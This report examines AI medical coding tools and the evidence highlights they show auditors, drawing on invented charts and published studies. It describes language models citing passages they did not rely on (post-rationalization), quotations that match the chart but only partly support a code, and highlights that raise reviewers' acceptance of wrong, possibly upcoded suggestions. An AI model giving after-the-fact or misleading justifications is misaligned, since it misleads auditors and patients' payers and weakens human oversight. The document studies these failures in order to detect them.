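Visit levels need their own relevance test, mainly for the problems element of the two-out-of-three rule. Under CPT rules, a problem counts only if the clinician evaluated or treated it at that visit. If the note records only that another doctor manages the problem, with no further assessment or coordination of care, the problem doesn't count.

Suppose the note for the man in the earlier example, who has stable high blood pressure and a prescription, ends with "1. Hypertension, stable, continue lisinopril. 2. Type 2 diabetes, sees endocrinology." The diabetes is real and documented, but nobody dealt with it that day, so only the blood pressure counts and the visit stays low. A tool that counts both diagnoses will bill a moderate visit. Moderate would be correct if the doctor had written "home glucose readings good, no change to metformin" for the diabetes.

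The auditor should also check the data element for double counting. A test counts at the visit where the clinician orders it, and reviewing the result at the next visit does not count again. For office visits, the clinician may instead choose the level by total time on the day of the visit. The auditor then checks that the chart records at least 20 minutes for a low-level visit by an established patient, or at least 30 for a moderate one. The level of an emergency department visit cannot be chosen by time.

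### Who may challenge the diagnosis itself

Under rule I.A.19 of the guidelines, the provider's statement that the patient has a condition "is sufficient", and coders don't base the code on the clinical criteria behind it. So if a doctor diagnoses malnutrition from a blood protein level that most specialists no longer trust, the coder codes malnutrition. *Coding Clinic* advised in 2016, in a passage quoted in HIA's *Code Assignment and Clinical Criteria*, that coders shouldn't disregard a documented diagnosis because of test results. It also said that if a reviewer later disagrees with the doctor about sepsis, that is a clinical issue.

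*Coding Clinic* allows a hospital to require its doctors to use a particular definition of a disease. In AHA Coding Clinic's *Omitting ICD-10-CM Codes* (2017), a reader asked whether the hospital could then drop codes for diagnoses that didn't meet the definition. Carr and colleagues report the answer that omitting them automatically is inappropriate. The hospital has to go back to the doctor. *Finding coding compliance at a crossroads, part 4*, from ACDIS, the association of documentation specialists, adds that the rule covers only coding and that clinical validation is a separate job.

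Opinions differ on who is competent to do that job. In 2011 Medicare told its recovery auditors, contractors who look for overpaid claims, that clinical validation was beyond a certified coder's skills and only a clinician could do it. ICD10monitor's *Can Only a Clinician Perform Clinical Validation?*, by the physician adviser Erica Remer, reports that in 2017 Medicare prohibited these contractors from doing it at all. Carr and colleagues found the same ban in the 2021 contract terms. Commercial insurers have no such restriction, and clinical validation has become one of their main grounds for denying payment.

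Remer was replying to another physician, Siraj Khatib, who had argued that only a bedside clinician can judge a patient's condition. She agrees that only the treating clinician truly can. But payment systems need someone to check, and she thinks an experienced chart reader can do so, including some people with a records background and no clinical license. Her complaint is about incentives, such as reviewers who work for a share of the savings and software that produces "a zillion denials in a matter of seconds". That seems right, because a nurse paid on contingency has a stronger reason to reject a borderline diagnosis than a salaried coder does, regardless of which of them is more skilled.

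A reviewer's credentials also don't determine which definition of a disease applies. CMS mostly doesn't define diseases, and payers and hospitals pick their own criteria. Sepsis is the standard example. Under the older definition, an infection plus two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, was enough. The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction, so the same patient can have sepsis under one definition but not the other. Colorado HCPF (2025), the state's Medicaid agency, lists Sepsis-3 among the standards that its contractor's nurses, coders and physicians apply, so hospitals there can at least know the test in advance. When a reviewer rejects a diagnosis without naming the criteria, as in the published account of the maternity anemia audit, the hospital can't check the decision.

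Federal audits of Medicare Advantage mostly don't address this dispute. CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* (2026) assigns the reviews to certified coders, who check whether a valid record contains the diagnosis. In January 2026, CMS told plans that software would support these coders but that people would make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding. Only a record that fails to support a payment category gets a second review, and a third if the first two disagree, so a coder's mistaken acceptance stands. A well-documented diagnosis that the patient never had could therefore pass the audit. It could still be a false claim under the government's theory in the Kaiser case if the rest of the chart contradicts it.

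A practical approach is for an auditor to list coding errors and doubts about clinical validity in separate columns. Coding errors go back to the coder, while doubts about clinical validity go to someone with clinical training, who names the criteria and asks the treating doctor. If the doctor's answer still doesn't fit the chart, the case goes to a further medical review.

The charts that follow are invented. The first four each have a wrong code, and the last one is missing a code.

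### A quotation that isn't in the chart

A woman has a normal delivery. The coding tool proposes code D62 and displays a quotation that it attributes to the next morning's progress note: "Acute blood loss anemia, start oral iron." The coder accepts the code, and the hospital's payment for the stay moves up a tier.

The progress note reads "Hemoglobin 9.4, start iron, recheck tomorrow." The auditor searches the rest of the chart for "anemia", "ABLA" and "blood loss", and finds nothing in the discharge summary, the consultations or the query log. No eligible clinician documented the condition, so the code fails on the first question and the auditor doesn't need to consider whether 9.4 is low enough to support the diagnosis.

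A highlight inside the original note would have exposed this error, because the quoted words are not in the note. When the quotation is printed beside the code, the error stays hidden until someone opens the note. The anemia may still be real, and the obstetrician's answer to a query could make D62 valid if it comes before the bill goes out. In Medicare Advantage, it is too late for that correction once an audit begins, and CMS warns that asking a provider to amend the record at that stage may have legal implications.

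### A stroke from 2019

A 78-year-old member of a Medicare Advantage plan sees her doctor in 2023 about a painful knee. The note lists "Ischemic stroke 2019, full recovery. Takes aspirin." under "past medical history". The software assigns I63.9, the code for a stroke happening now, which raises the plan's payment.

The correct code is Z86.73, a personal history of stroke, which adds nothing to the risk score. A doctor recorded the stroke at an eligible visit, but the year and the words "full recovery" show that it is a past illness. She takes aspirin to prevent another stroke, so it doesn't count as treatment for the old one. CMS and NCHS provide history codes for this situation, where an old condition influences current care. If she still had a weak arm, the coder would use a code for the lasting effects of a stroke.

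The Inspector General's auditors found no support for any of the 97 stroke codes they reviewed that fit this pattern. A single highlight could reveal the problem if it covers the whole line. If it stops after "Ischemic stroke", the code looks supported.

### Low sodium on the discharge summary

A 40-year-old man has his appendix removed. His sodium is 133 on admission, just under the usual lower limit of 135, and 136 on the routine blood panel the next morning. The discharge summary lists "hyponatremia", the medical term for low sodium, as the fourth diagnosis. The hospital bills the code for it, E87.1, which counts as a complication (CC) and is the only CC on the claim.

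The code matches the condition the doctor documented. The hospital can also cite a guideline that coders should ordinarily code a diagnosis in the final summary. But that guideline is part of the rules for additional diagnoses, which still require some effect on care. The auditor reads the orders, progress notes and nursing notes and finds no sodium treatment, no remark on the cause, no extra test and no delay in discharge. The second panel was not an extra test because it came from the standard surgical order set, which the surgeon signed before anyone had seen the first result.

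The hyponatremia code is wrong because the chart shows no response to the low sodium, and no single highlighted sentence can show that absence. The highlight would fall on "hyponatremia" in the discharge summary, which is genuine. This is also the most arguable of the wrong codes, since a coder could count the repeat panel as monitoring. Carr and colleagues warn that such codes draw denials when the chart doesn't show more than routine care, and give acute blood loss anemia after surgery as a common example. One line from the surgeon, such as "sodium 133, probably from vomiting, repeat in the morning", would have made the code valid.

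### A kidney injury in the normal range

A 70-year-old man comes into the hospital with pneumonia. On the second day, his doctor writes, "Acute kidney injury. Give fluids, recheck creatinine." Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to clear it. The hospital bills N17.9 for the kidney injury, and it is again the only CC on the claim.

This code passes on documentation, wording and relevance, since the doctor named the condition, treated it and ordered a test. The auditor then checks the measurements. Creatinine was 1.1 milligrams per deciliter on the first day, 1.3 on the second and 1.1 on the third, and the man's urine output was normal throughout. The usual criteria, from the international kidney guidelines group KDIGO, require a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours, a rise to at least 1.5 times the baseline within seven days, or very low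 urine output for at least six hours. The man meets none of them, since his creatinine rose by only 0.2, to about 1.2 times the first value.

The auditor should still look for earlier results before deciding. If a clinic had measured his creatinine at 0.8 the week before, 1.3 would be more than 1.6 times his baseline and the diagnosis would stand. In this example, last month's value was also 1.1, so the code has coding validity but not clinical validity. A coder can't simply delete it, so the reviewer sends the doctor a query that lists the values and asks whether the diagnosis is still right.

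The highlighted sentence would give the doctor's own diagnosis and the treatment, and it is the most persuasive of the four. A reviewer can spot the problem only from the series of creatinine results, and only if they know the thresholds.

### A pressure ulcer billed too low

A man arrives from a nursing home with a urinary infection. The admitting doctor writes "Pressure ulcer over sacrum, present on arrival, wound care to see." The wound nurse's note that afternoon reads "Sacral ulcer, stage 3, 4 by 3 cm, fat visible, no bone." Nurses change the dressing every day. The coding tool, which reads only physicians' notes, proposes L89.159, a sacral pressure ulcer of unspecified stage, and the coder accepts it.

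The auditor asks the same four questions. The doctor diagnosed the ulcer, and a nurse may supply the stage. Their notes together lead to L89.153, the stage 3 code. The daily dressings satisfy the relevance rule, and visible fat without exposed bone fits the definition of stage 3. The hospital should have billed L89.153, which counts as a major complication (MCC) because the ulcer was present on admission. If the doctor had written only "sacral wound", the coder could not have taken the diagnosis from the nurse's note and would have had to ask the doctor.

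The highlighted sentence from the doctor supports the code on the bill, so a reviewer who checks only whether the highlight justifies the code will pass it, and the hospital will lose the money. To find the error, the reviewer needs a second passage, from a note that the tool never read.

An insurer's auditor has little reason to report a missed code. In federal audits of Medicare Advantage, CMS lets a newly found condition offset an overpayment only if it belongs to the same family of conditions as one the plan had already billed, and it can never increase the plan's payment. A hospital's own auditor can apply the rules evenly, and should record the relevant passages, the rule, and the difference in payment for missed codes as well as wrong ones.

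## How evidence highlights are produced and what they show

A highlighted passage, or evidence span, would have exposed some of the errors in the invented charts above and made others look sound. In some products, the span comes close to showing why the tool chose the code. In others, one program picks the code and a second one then searches the chart for words that fit it. Both kinds of span look the same on the reviewer's screen, so it is easy to read either as the tool's reason for the code.

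### Four ways to produce a span

Classifiers score a note against every code they cover, and they can produce a span from the same calculation. Many use attention, which gives every word in the note a weight for each code, with the weights adding up to 1. The program takes a weighted average of the words' numerical representations and converts it into a probability for the code. The tool then highlights the words whose weights exceed a cutoff. For D62, these might be "anemia", "loss" and "iron".

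Attention shows which words the program weighted most, but not how they affected the score. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) tested whether researchers could shift the weights to other words without changing the prediction. Where they can, the highlighted words aren't the full explanation. Gradient methods come closer to measuring a word's influence because they calculate how much a code's score would change if the numbers representing the word changed slightly. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024) introduced AttInGrad, which combines attention with gradients. With extra training to make the classifier more robust, it produced highlights about as good as those of a classifier that had learned from human-marked passages. *DARE* (2023) reports that small, medically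 plausible changes to a text can still shift highlights based on word scores.

Other tools find the span first and code it afterwards. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model to write a supporting passage and then its code, as a human coder would, using 200,000 short passages paired with codes and only 248 complete documents. The model outscored coding systems built on GPT-5. Writing the passage first makes it more likely that the passage influenced the code, but doesn't guarantee it, because the model has read the whole note before it writes either. *KREL* (2026) describes a system that locates spans and then has a language model rate each candidate code as supported, possible or not supported. That model also sees the full note.

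A general language model can also give a code and a supporting quotation in one answer. The quotation may reflect the text the model used to choose the code, or the model may have selected it afterward to fit the code.

Finally, a tool can search for supporting passages after a code has been assigned. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, gave language models a discharge summary, a code and its description, and asked for the related passages. Hospital coders had assigned those codes years earlier, so the passages could not show why the coders chose them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe support added afterwards as unfaithful by design.

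| How the tool gets the span | Does it show why the tool proposed the code? |
|---|---|
| Attention or gradient scores | Partly, because the scores come from the calculation that produced the code |
| Span first, then code | Yes, if the coding step receives only the span; otherwise probably, but not certainly |
| Model quotes its own support | Possibly, but the quotation alone can't settle it |
| Search after the code is chosen | No, it shows only text compatible with the code |

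An auditor should ask the vendor which method the product uses to produce its highlights, and whether the step that picks the code receives the whole note or only the highlighted text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge a span by two separate standards. It is faithful if it reflects what drove the prediction, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. Li and colleagues test faithfulness by editing notes and running the classifier again, once on the highlighted words alone and once on the note without them:

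sufficiency = result on the whole note − result on the highlighted words alone

comprehensiveness = result on the whole note − result on the note without the highlighted words

A faithful span has a low sufficiency figure, because the highlighted words alone reproduce the result, and a high comprehensiveness figure, because the result does not hold without them. Li and colleagues calculate these figures over whole datasets, but the same test works on one code in one chart.

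Suppose the obstetrician has documented acute blood loss anemia, and the discharge medications include ferrous sulfate, the iron tablets. A classifier gives D62 a score of 0.92. An auditor with a test copy of the software edits the note and gets these invented results:

| Text the classifier reads | Score for D62 |
|---|---|
| Whole note | 0.92 |
| Only "acute blood loss anemia" | 0.35 |
| Everything except "acute blood loss anemia" | 0.88 |
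| Only "ferrous sulfate" | 0.84 |
| Everything except "ferrous sulfate" | 0.30 |

Any reviewer would find the diagnosis convincing, but deleting it barely changes the classifier's score. The classifier relies on the iron tablets, perhaps because it learned from claims on which coders gave D62 to most women who went home with them. The code is right on this chart, but the tool also proposes D62 for the next woman, who has taken iron throughout her pregnancy and lost very little blood. Highlighting "ferrous sulfate" on the first chart would have looked like a poor reason for the code, but it would have warned the reviewer about the flaw that a highlight on the diagnosis would have hidden.

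In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found that real classifiers highlighted "ACE", a class of blood pressure drugs, along with "hypertension", and the antiviral "acyclovir" along with "shingles". They ask whether a drug should count as evidence at all. For a coder it mostly should not, as with the metformin prescription earlier. But if the classifier relied on the drug name, a vendor that filtered drugs out of the highlights would make them more plausible but less faithful.

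Charts often mention a condition more than once, which complicates the deletion test. Beckh and colleagues found "hypertension" highlighted in four places in one text, so deleting a single mention might change nothing even if the classifier relied on the word. Li and colleagues tested a classifier on only the 200 words or word fragments with the most attention, between 11 and 16 percent of the note. It kept most of its precision, which fell by 10 percent on the 50 most common codes and by 25 percent on the full set. Yet deleting those same words hurt this classifier less than it hurt another one they tested, probably because it could recover the information from the rest of the note. An auditor should therefore delete every mention of the condition before concluding that a highlight is unfaithful.

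Language models can cite a passage they didn't use, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their example, a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often this happens. They had a model answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite its source for each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was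 still among the passages.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0, 9.1, 14.8 and 2.9 percent of cases across four sets of questions. It never moved there without the added words. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57 percent with a different, much larger model. Both studies used general knowledge questions, so their rates don't apply directly to coding. But charts are full of copied text. If "acute blood loss anemia" appears both in today's note and in a problem list carried over from an earlier admission, a model that matches words could cite either one.

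### What coders marked, and how well tools match it

Measuring plausibility requires charts in which people have marked the evidence. In *MDACE* (2023), Cheng, Jafari and colleagues describe the first public set of such charts for medical coding. Professional coders highlighted the words that supported each code in intensive care records from a Boston hospital. One team coded 302 inpatient charts and marked 3,934 spans of text, and another coded 52 charts for doctors' fees and marked 5,563.

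The inpatient team marked far fewer spans per chart because it worked as coders normally do, stopping once it had enough evidence for a code, even if equally good evidence appeared later. The doctors' fee team tried to mark everything. The inpatient charts have about 1.2 spans per code and the others have 3.4. A tool can therefore lose points for highlighting a second, equally good passage in an inpatient chart. A coder's own highlight may also be an incomplete summary of the chart, because the coder may have stopped reading for that code.

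The coders also disagreed at first. On three charts that two coders marked independently, agreement was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the doctors' fee team, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some had marked the same fact in different places, and some had skipped codes that billing doesn't require. After discussion, agreement rose above 0.95. The inpatient team also confirmed only 45 percent of the codes the hospital had originally assigned. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was because of changes in coding rules and missing documents, since more than 37 percent of the stays had no operative notes.

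The location of the evidence depends on the kind of bill. Discharge summaries held 87 percent of the inpatient spans but only 28 percent of the spans for doctors' fees, so a tool that reads only discharge summaries would miss most of the evidence for doctors' fees. Beckh and colleagues found that inpatient evidence clustered at the beginning and end of discharge summaries and toward the end of physician notes, so an auditor who skims only the opening of a document will miss much of it. They had expected coders who stop at sufficient evidence to mark passages nearer the top, but those coders did not.

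Tools usually highlight the right area but not the exact phrase. In the test by Beckh and colleagues, the best classifier picked out at least one correct word or word fragment in roughly 80 percent of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 highlights and found that their model got 30 of 33 single-word spans exactly right but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted "peptic" instead of "peptic ulcer disease". The human coders also sometimes left out modifiers such as "acute", which determines whether D62 applies.

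These scores also leave out the codes that matter most in an audit, which are those the tool proposes but the human coders did not assign. There is no human-marked evidence to compare the tool's highlights with for these codes, and Beckh and colleagues point out that such cases can't readily be scored. The 80 percent therefore applies only to codes that belong on the chart, and this work doesn't show how convincing the highlights look on codes that don't belong there.

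Li and colleagues built a successor to MDACE from 150 more recent discharge summaries, in which annotators with medical training marked 5,391 passages, or about 36 per note. They compared tools with these marks using F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and counted words rather than whole passages. Google's Gemini 2 Flash, which searched for supporting text after the code was chosen, scored 0.30. The three attention-based classifiers scored between 0.03 and 0.05, partly because each had to highlight 200 words per code. Gemini's score is better than it sounds, because when a second person annotated part of 13 notes, the two people's F1 against each other was only 0.53. Although Gemini's highlights came closest to the human ones, they can't show why anyone chose the code.

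Developers can also make highlights more convincing without making the codes more accurate. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the human-marked spans, and its F1 for highlights rose from 0.32 to 0.37 while its F1 for codes stayed at 0.58. Li and colleagues found a smaller gain in highlights, also with no improvement in coding. After such an update, a vendor could truthfully advertise better evidence even though the share of wrong codes had not changed. Experiments with reviewers would be needed to show whether they would then catch more or fewer of the wrong codes.

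### When the tool finds no support

To build their library of passages, Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave a language model hospital discharge summaries with the codes already assigned and asked it to find the passage that directly supported each code or report that it found no evidence. Of 1,765,371 assigned codes, the model found support for 78.2 percent and none for 20.6 percent. The researchers' software couldn't read the model's answers for the remaining 1.2 percent.

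The unsupported fifth of the codes were not necessarily false, because the public dataset contains only discharge summaries, while the hospital's coders had the whole chart. Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore attribute much of the gap to missing documents. Li and colleagues, whose 150 notes come from the same dataset, attribute it mostly to coding errors. Their annotators found support for about 93 percent of the codes, which suggests that the software also missed some support. Neither team had the full charts, so neither could determine how many of the unsupported codes were wrong.

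D62 appears twice on the list of unsupported codes that Li and colleagues published. In each case, the coder may have added the code because of a low blood count, or the diagnosis may be in a progress note or a doctor's answer to a query. A missing highlight gives an auditor reason to search the documents that the tool didn't read. If those contain no diagnosis either, the code fails the audit.

Auditors can also learn from missing highlights by comparing them across many stays. Suppose a hospital's tool finds no support for 30 percent of the D62 codes that decide the payment tier, but for only 10 percent of those on stays that already have another complication. The tool reads the same kinds of documents in both groups, so missing notes probably don't explain the difference. The hospital may be adding D62 on weaker evidence when the code raises its payment.

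This works only if the tool can return no evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues let the model return nothing so that it would not have to invent support. Li and colleagues prompted the model for related passages without mentioning that there might be none. An auditor can test a product by giving it a chart with a code that plainly doesn't belong and checking whether the product still highlights something.

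A program can also highlight a passage that doesn't justify the code. When another language model checked the first version of the passage library, it judged that only 77 percent of the passages supported their exact code, including details such as whether a condition was acute. The library kept a limited number of distinct passages per code, so this percentage can't be applied to the 1.4 million supported codes.

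### Rewritten and incomplete quotations

Language models don't always copy accurately. Li and colleagues told their model three times in one prompt to keep passages as they were in the note, but it still altered some. In tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, about 99 percent of the quoted passages appeared word for word in the source. The exceptions were mostly harmless, such as a misspelling of "macrocytosis" or "ventricular fibrillation" in place of "vfib". In one quotation, "anemia" became "emia".

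A simple text search can catch altered quotations, and one billing-verification design, *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026), requires verbatim evidence. Trouble starts when software repairs the quotation by matching it to the nearest similar text. Li and colleagues did this to compare the models' passages with human ones. Their program looks for text with the same beginning and end as the quotation and scores it:

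match = shared words ÷ words in the quotation + shared words ÷ words in the chart text

A perfect match scores 2, and they kept anything above 1.7. Suppose the model quotes "acute blood loss anemia" and the closest text in the chart is "acute blood loss without anemia". All four quoted words are among the chart's five, so the score is 4/4 + 4/5 = 1.8, and the match passes. As with the invented quotation earlier, the reviewer will notice the error only if the tool highlights the chart's text, which includes "without". An auditor should ask whether the screen displays the chart's text or the model's, and whether the log keeps both.

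A quotation can match its source exactly and still not fully support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 language models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and quote the source for every claim. Claude Opus 5 had an exact quotation for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. The best models had full support for 72 to 78 percent. Quotations that fell short typically supported part of the claim. One answer advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without giving the week.

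After a second search of the guideline sections that the model had read, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent. Most of the missing support was therefore in those sections, and an incomplete quotation is weak evidence that a claim is false. However, the test was a favorable one because the guidelines could answer the questions.

D62 applies only if the patient has anemia, the anemia is acute, and blood loss caused it. A highlight on "anemia" is exact but supports only the first of these. The auditor should check each part of the code's description against the highlighted words, then look in the rest of the chart for evidence of any part they don't support.

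### Why highlights leave out the evidence against a code

Suppose an obstetrician writes "acute blood loss anemia" after a delivery. The patient was already anemic at her last prenatal visit, with a hemoglobin of 9.6. It was 9.4 the morning after the birth, and the delivery record gives a blood loss of 200 milliliters, which is small. Every method described above would probably highlight the obstetrician's words, but none is designed to highlight the hemoglobin values and blood loss that undermine the diagnosis.

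Attention weights are never negative, so a highlight on a word such as "no" looks the same whether the word raised or lowered the code's score. Gradients can distinguish the two by their sign, but AttInGrad, as Beckh and colleagues describe it, reduces a word's gradient values to a single size, which discards the sign. Even with the sign, the tool would show only what lowered this classifier's score, so it would not highlight prenatal blood tests if the classifier ignored them.

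Language models look for supporting passages because they are instructed to. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ask for passages that "support diagnostic coding", while Li and colleagues ask for passages related to the code. The second instruction could bring up a contrary passage, but the tool would list it unlabeled among the supporting ones. *KREL* goes further by allowing a rating of "not supported", but the rating doesn't show the reviewer the prenatal blood test.

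The benchmarks also favor highlighting only text that supports a code. Cheng and colleagues note that other evidence datasets usually ask people to mark text that supports or refutes a claim. In MDACE, coders marked only support. If a tool highlighted the prenatal hemoglobin as a reason to doubt D62, the benchmark would count that highlight as an error, so a developer who tunes a product to the benchmark will remove such highlights.

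Some objections to a code, like the missing response in the earlier sodium example, have no text to highlight. A tool could search separately for reasons to reject a code, such as an older date, a normal test or a statement that rules the condition out. That search would need the same checks as the search for support, since a model asked for objections may also produce invalid ones. When the tool finds no treatment, the most useful output would be a list of the orders and notes it searched.

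## Whether highlights help reviewers catch biased suggestions

A highlight that contains only the text supporting a code can still help a reviewer who starts checking there, but it does harm when the reviewer takes it as proof. Finding out which happens more often would require giving reviewers a batch of codes that includes wrong ones, showing highlights to half of the reviewers, and counting how many wrong codes each group catches.

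Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether highlights help medical coders or billing auditors catch biased suggestions. One of the tools in the Taiwanese trial highlighted key terms, and coders rated it less favorably than BioMistral, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether it helped coders catch errors. In Scandinavia, Chomutare and colleagues measured time and overall accuracy. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of coders who saw supporting passages but were not tested with planted errors, and of doctors, students and paid volunteers who were given wrong AI answers in other kinds of work.

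### Coders who saw supporting passages

*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment with four coders on Chinese hospital records. Two had less than two years of experience and two had between two and five. They coded 100 records in three ways: alone, with codes from an existing classifier, and with codes and supporting passages from the researchers' own system. The coders waited three weeks between rounds to forget the records. Two more experienced coders set the correct answers.

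With the codes and passages, the novices were 8.65 percent more accurate than when they worked alone, and the others were 3.35 percent more accurate. Coding speed rose by 34 and 37 percent, respectively. The gains over the classifier's suggestions were 6.66 and 3.30 percent, but the new system also proposed better codes than the classifier did, so the passages may explain only part of these gains. The experiment didn't measure how often coders accepted a wrong code because a passage seemed to support it.

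You and colleagues then had the two intermediate coders rate the passages. The coders judged that the passages fully supported the code in almost half of cases and partly supported it in nearly half. They rated only 3.84 percent useless. By the researchers' definition, full support lets a coder "skip reviewing the entire medical record". Skipping the rest of the record probably explains much of the time saved, but it's safe only if the rest contains no evidence against the code. In the invented kidney injury chart, the doctor's sentence would probably earn the top rating, and the coder would never reach the creatinine results.

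Coders reject irrelevant passages much more often than people without coding experience. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, had six certified coders and two lay raters judge passages for 3,813 codes. The project came from the University of Illinois Chicago and AKASA, which now sells autonomous inpatient coding. The lay raters found 79.8 percent of the passages selected using a classifier's attention weights informative, and the coders 62.3 percent. For passages from a simpler model that imitated the classifier, the figures were 57.3 and 9.4 percent. One passage offered as evidence of tooth decay centered on a heart catheterization.

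The raters judged whether a passage explained the code, not whether the patient should have the code. A coder who would readily reject the heart catheterization might still accept the word "hyponatremia" as support for a hyponatremia code that doesn't belong on the bill.

### The same answers with and without highlights

To isolate the effect of highlighting, researchers have to show people the same suggestions with and without it. *HoT* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which 63 students checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The highlights marked the facts in each question that the answer relied on. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each.

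| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Highlights made students faster and more likely to accept suggestions. This raised their scores when the suggestion was right, but lowered them three times as much when it was wrong. Scores varied a lot between students, but with roughly 30 in each group, a 17-point gap is probably not due to chance.

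*HoT* also estimates that highlights would improve accuracy over a whole set of answers, since models are usually right. At these rates, that is correct whenever fewer than about 25 percent of the answers are wrong. But an auditor wants to know how many wrong codes end up on claims, and highlights increase that number.

Several things limit how far this carries over to coding. The students weren't experts, and their questions were short enough to read in full, while a hospital chart can run to many thousands of words. Without highlights, a coder with seven minutes may miss far more than 28 percent of the errors. The students also saw a wrong answer every other time, which probably kept them alert, so a coder who sees mostly correct suggestions may check less carefully.

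### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed study of what to show reviewers is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers built a program that checks whether a sentence from an AI model is accurate. It searches the web, quotes the pages it finds, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the program's output.

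The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the program was least confident. Its verdict was right on only 60.5 percent of them.

| What the raters saw | Rater accuracy when the program was right | Rater accuracy when the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
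| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quoted evidence alone was the only kind of help that improved raters' accuracy when the program was right without reducing it when the program was wrong. On the program's mistakes, a verdict with only a confidence score made raters significantly less accurate, while a verdict alone did not have a statistically significant harmful effect. Jain and colleagues also had the program argue both for "accurate" and for "inaccurate". Raters who saw both arguments did about as well as those without help, so they may have ignored the arguments.

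The fact-checking result doesn't show that evidence highlights are safe in coding, because a proposed code is itself a verdict. A screen that shows D62 beside a highlighted phrase is closer to the displays that caused over-reliance than to the evidence-only display, which didn't. A comparable coding screen would hide the proposed code and show the reviewer every passage about anemia, blood loss and hemoglobin. The fact-checking program also looked for evidence for or against each claim, while coding tools mostly look for support. And the web pages it quoted may have been accurate even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

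The benefit also faded as the raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, unaided accuracy over all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the difficult sentences, quoted evidence no longer helped, and raters did worse with the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, than with no help. Certified coders are more like these practiced raters than like beginners, so the eight-point gain in the table probably overstates the benefit for them.

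The best overall result, 91.3 percent, came from accepting the program's verdict when its confidence was high and giving the remaining sentences to several raters with quoted evidence. The program alone reached 87.7 percent. Autonomous coding software similarly sends doubtful charts to people. This approach depends on the software having low confidence when it is wrong. A classifier trained on years of overcoded D62 claims would have high confidence in its wrong codes, so reviewers would never see those charts, however good the highlights were.

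### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians show the same pattern when an AI tool cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer and its cited sources from a system called CORA. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own.

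The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In some cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. When physicians judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 of these cases (92 percent). When they judged that at least one citation did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35 percent).

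Those groups are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have read the sources more generously, so their earlier doubt probably explains some of the gap, though the gap is very large. The physicians also had to rate every source, which makes people read it, and a coder working through a queue doesn't have to do that.

Across the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was also right more often when most of them thought a citation supported its answer (92.9 percent, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise). Those percentages imply about 24 wrong answers, 11 of them with a citation that most physicians found supportive. A careful reader had a fair chance of rejecting the other 13, which had no such citation.

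The value of citations depends heavily on the kind of errors the tool makes. Citations help reviewers catch unsupported suggestions, but make them more likely to accept wrong suggestions that come with plausible text. Nobody has published how wrong coding suggestions divide between these two types.

### A deliberately biased tool

In these experiments, the AI's mistakes were scattered, but a coding tool that leans toward higher-paying codes repeats the same kind of mistake. The closest test of repeated mistakes is a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether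 pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

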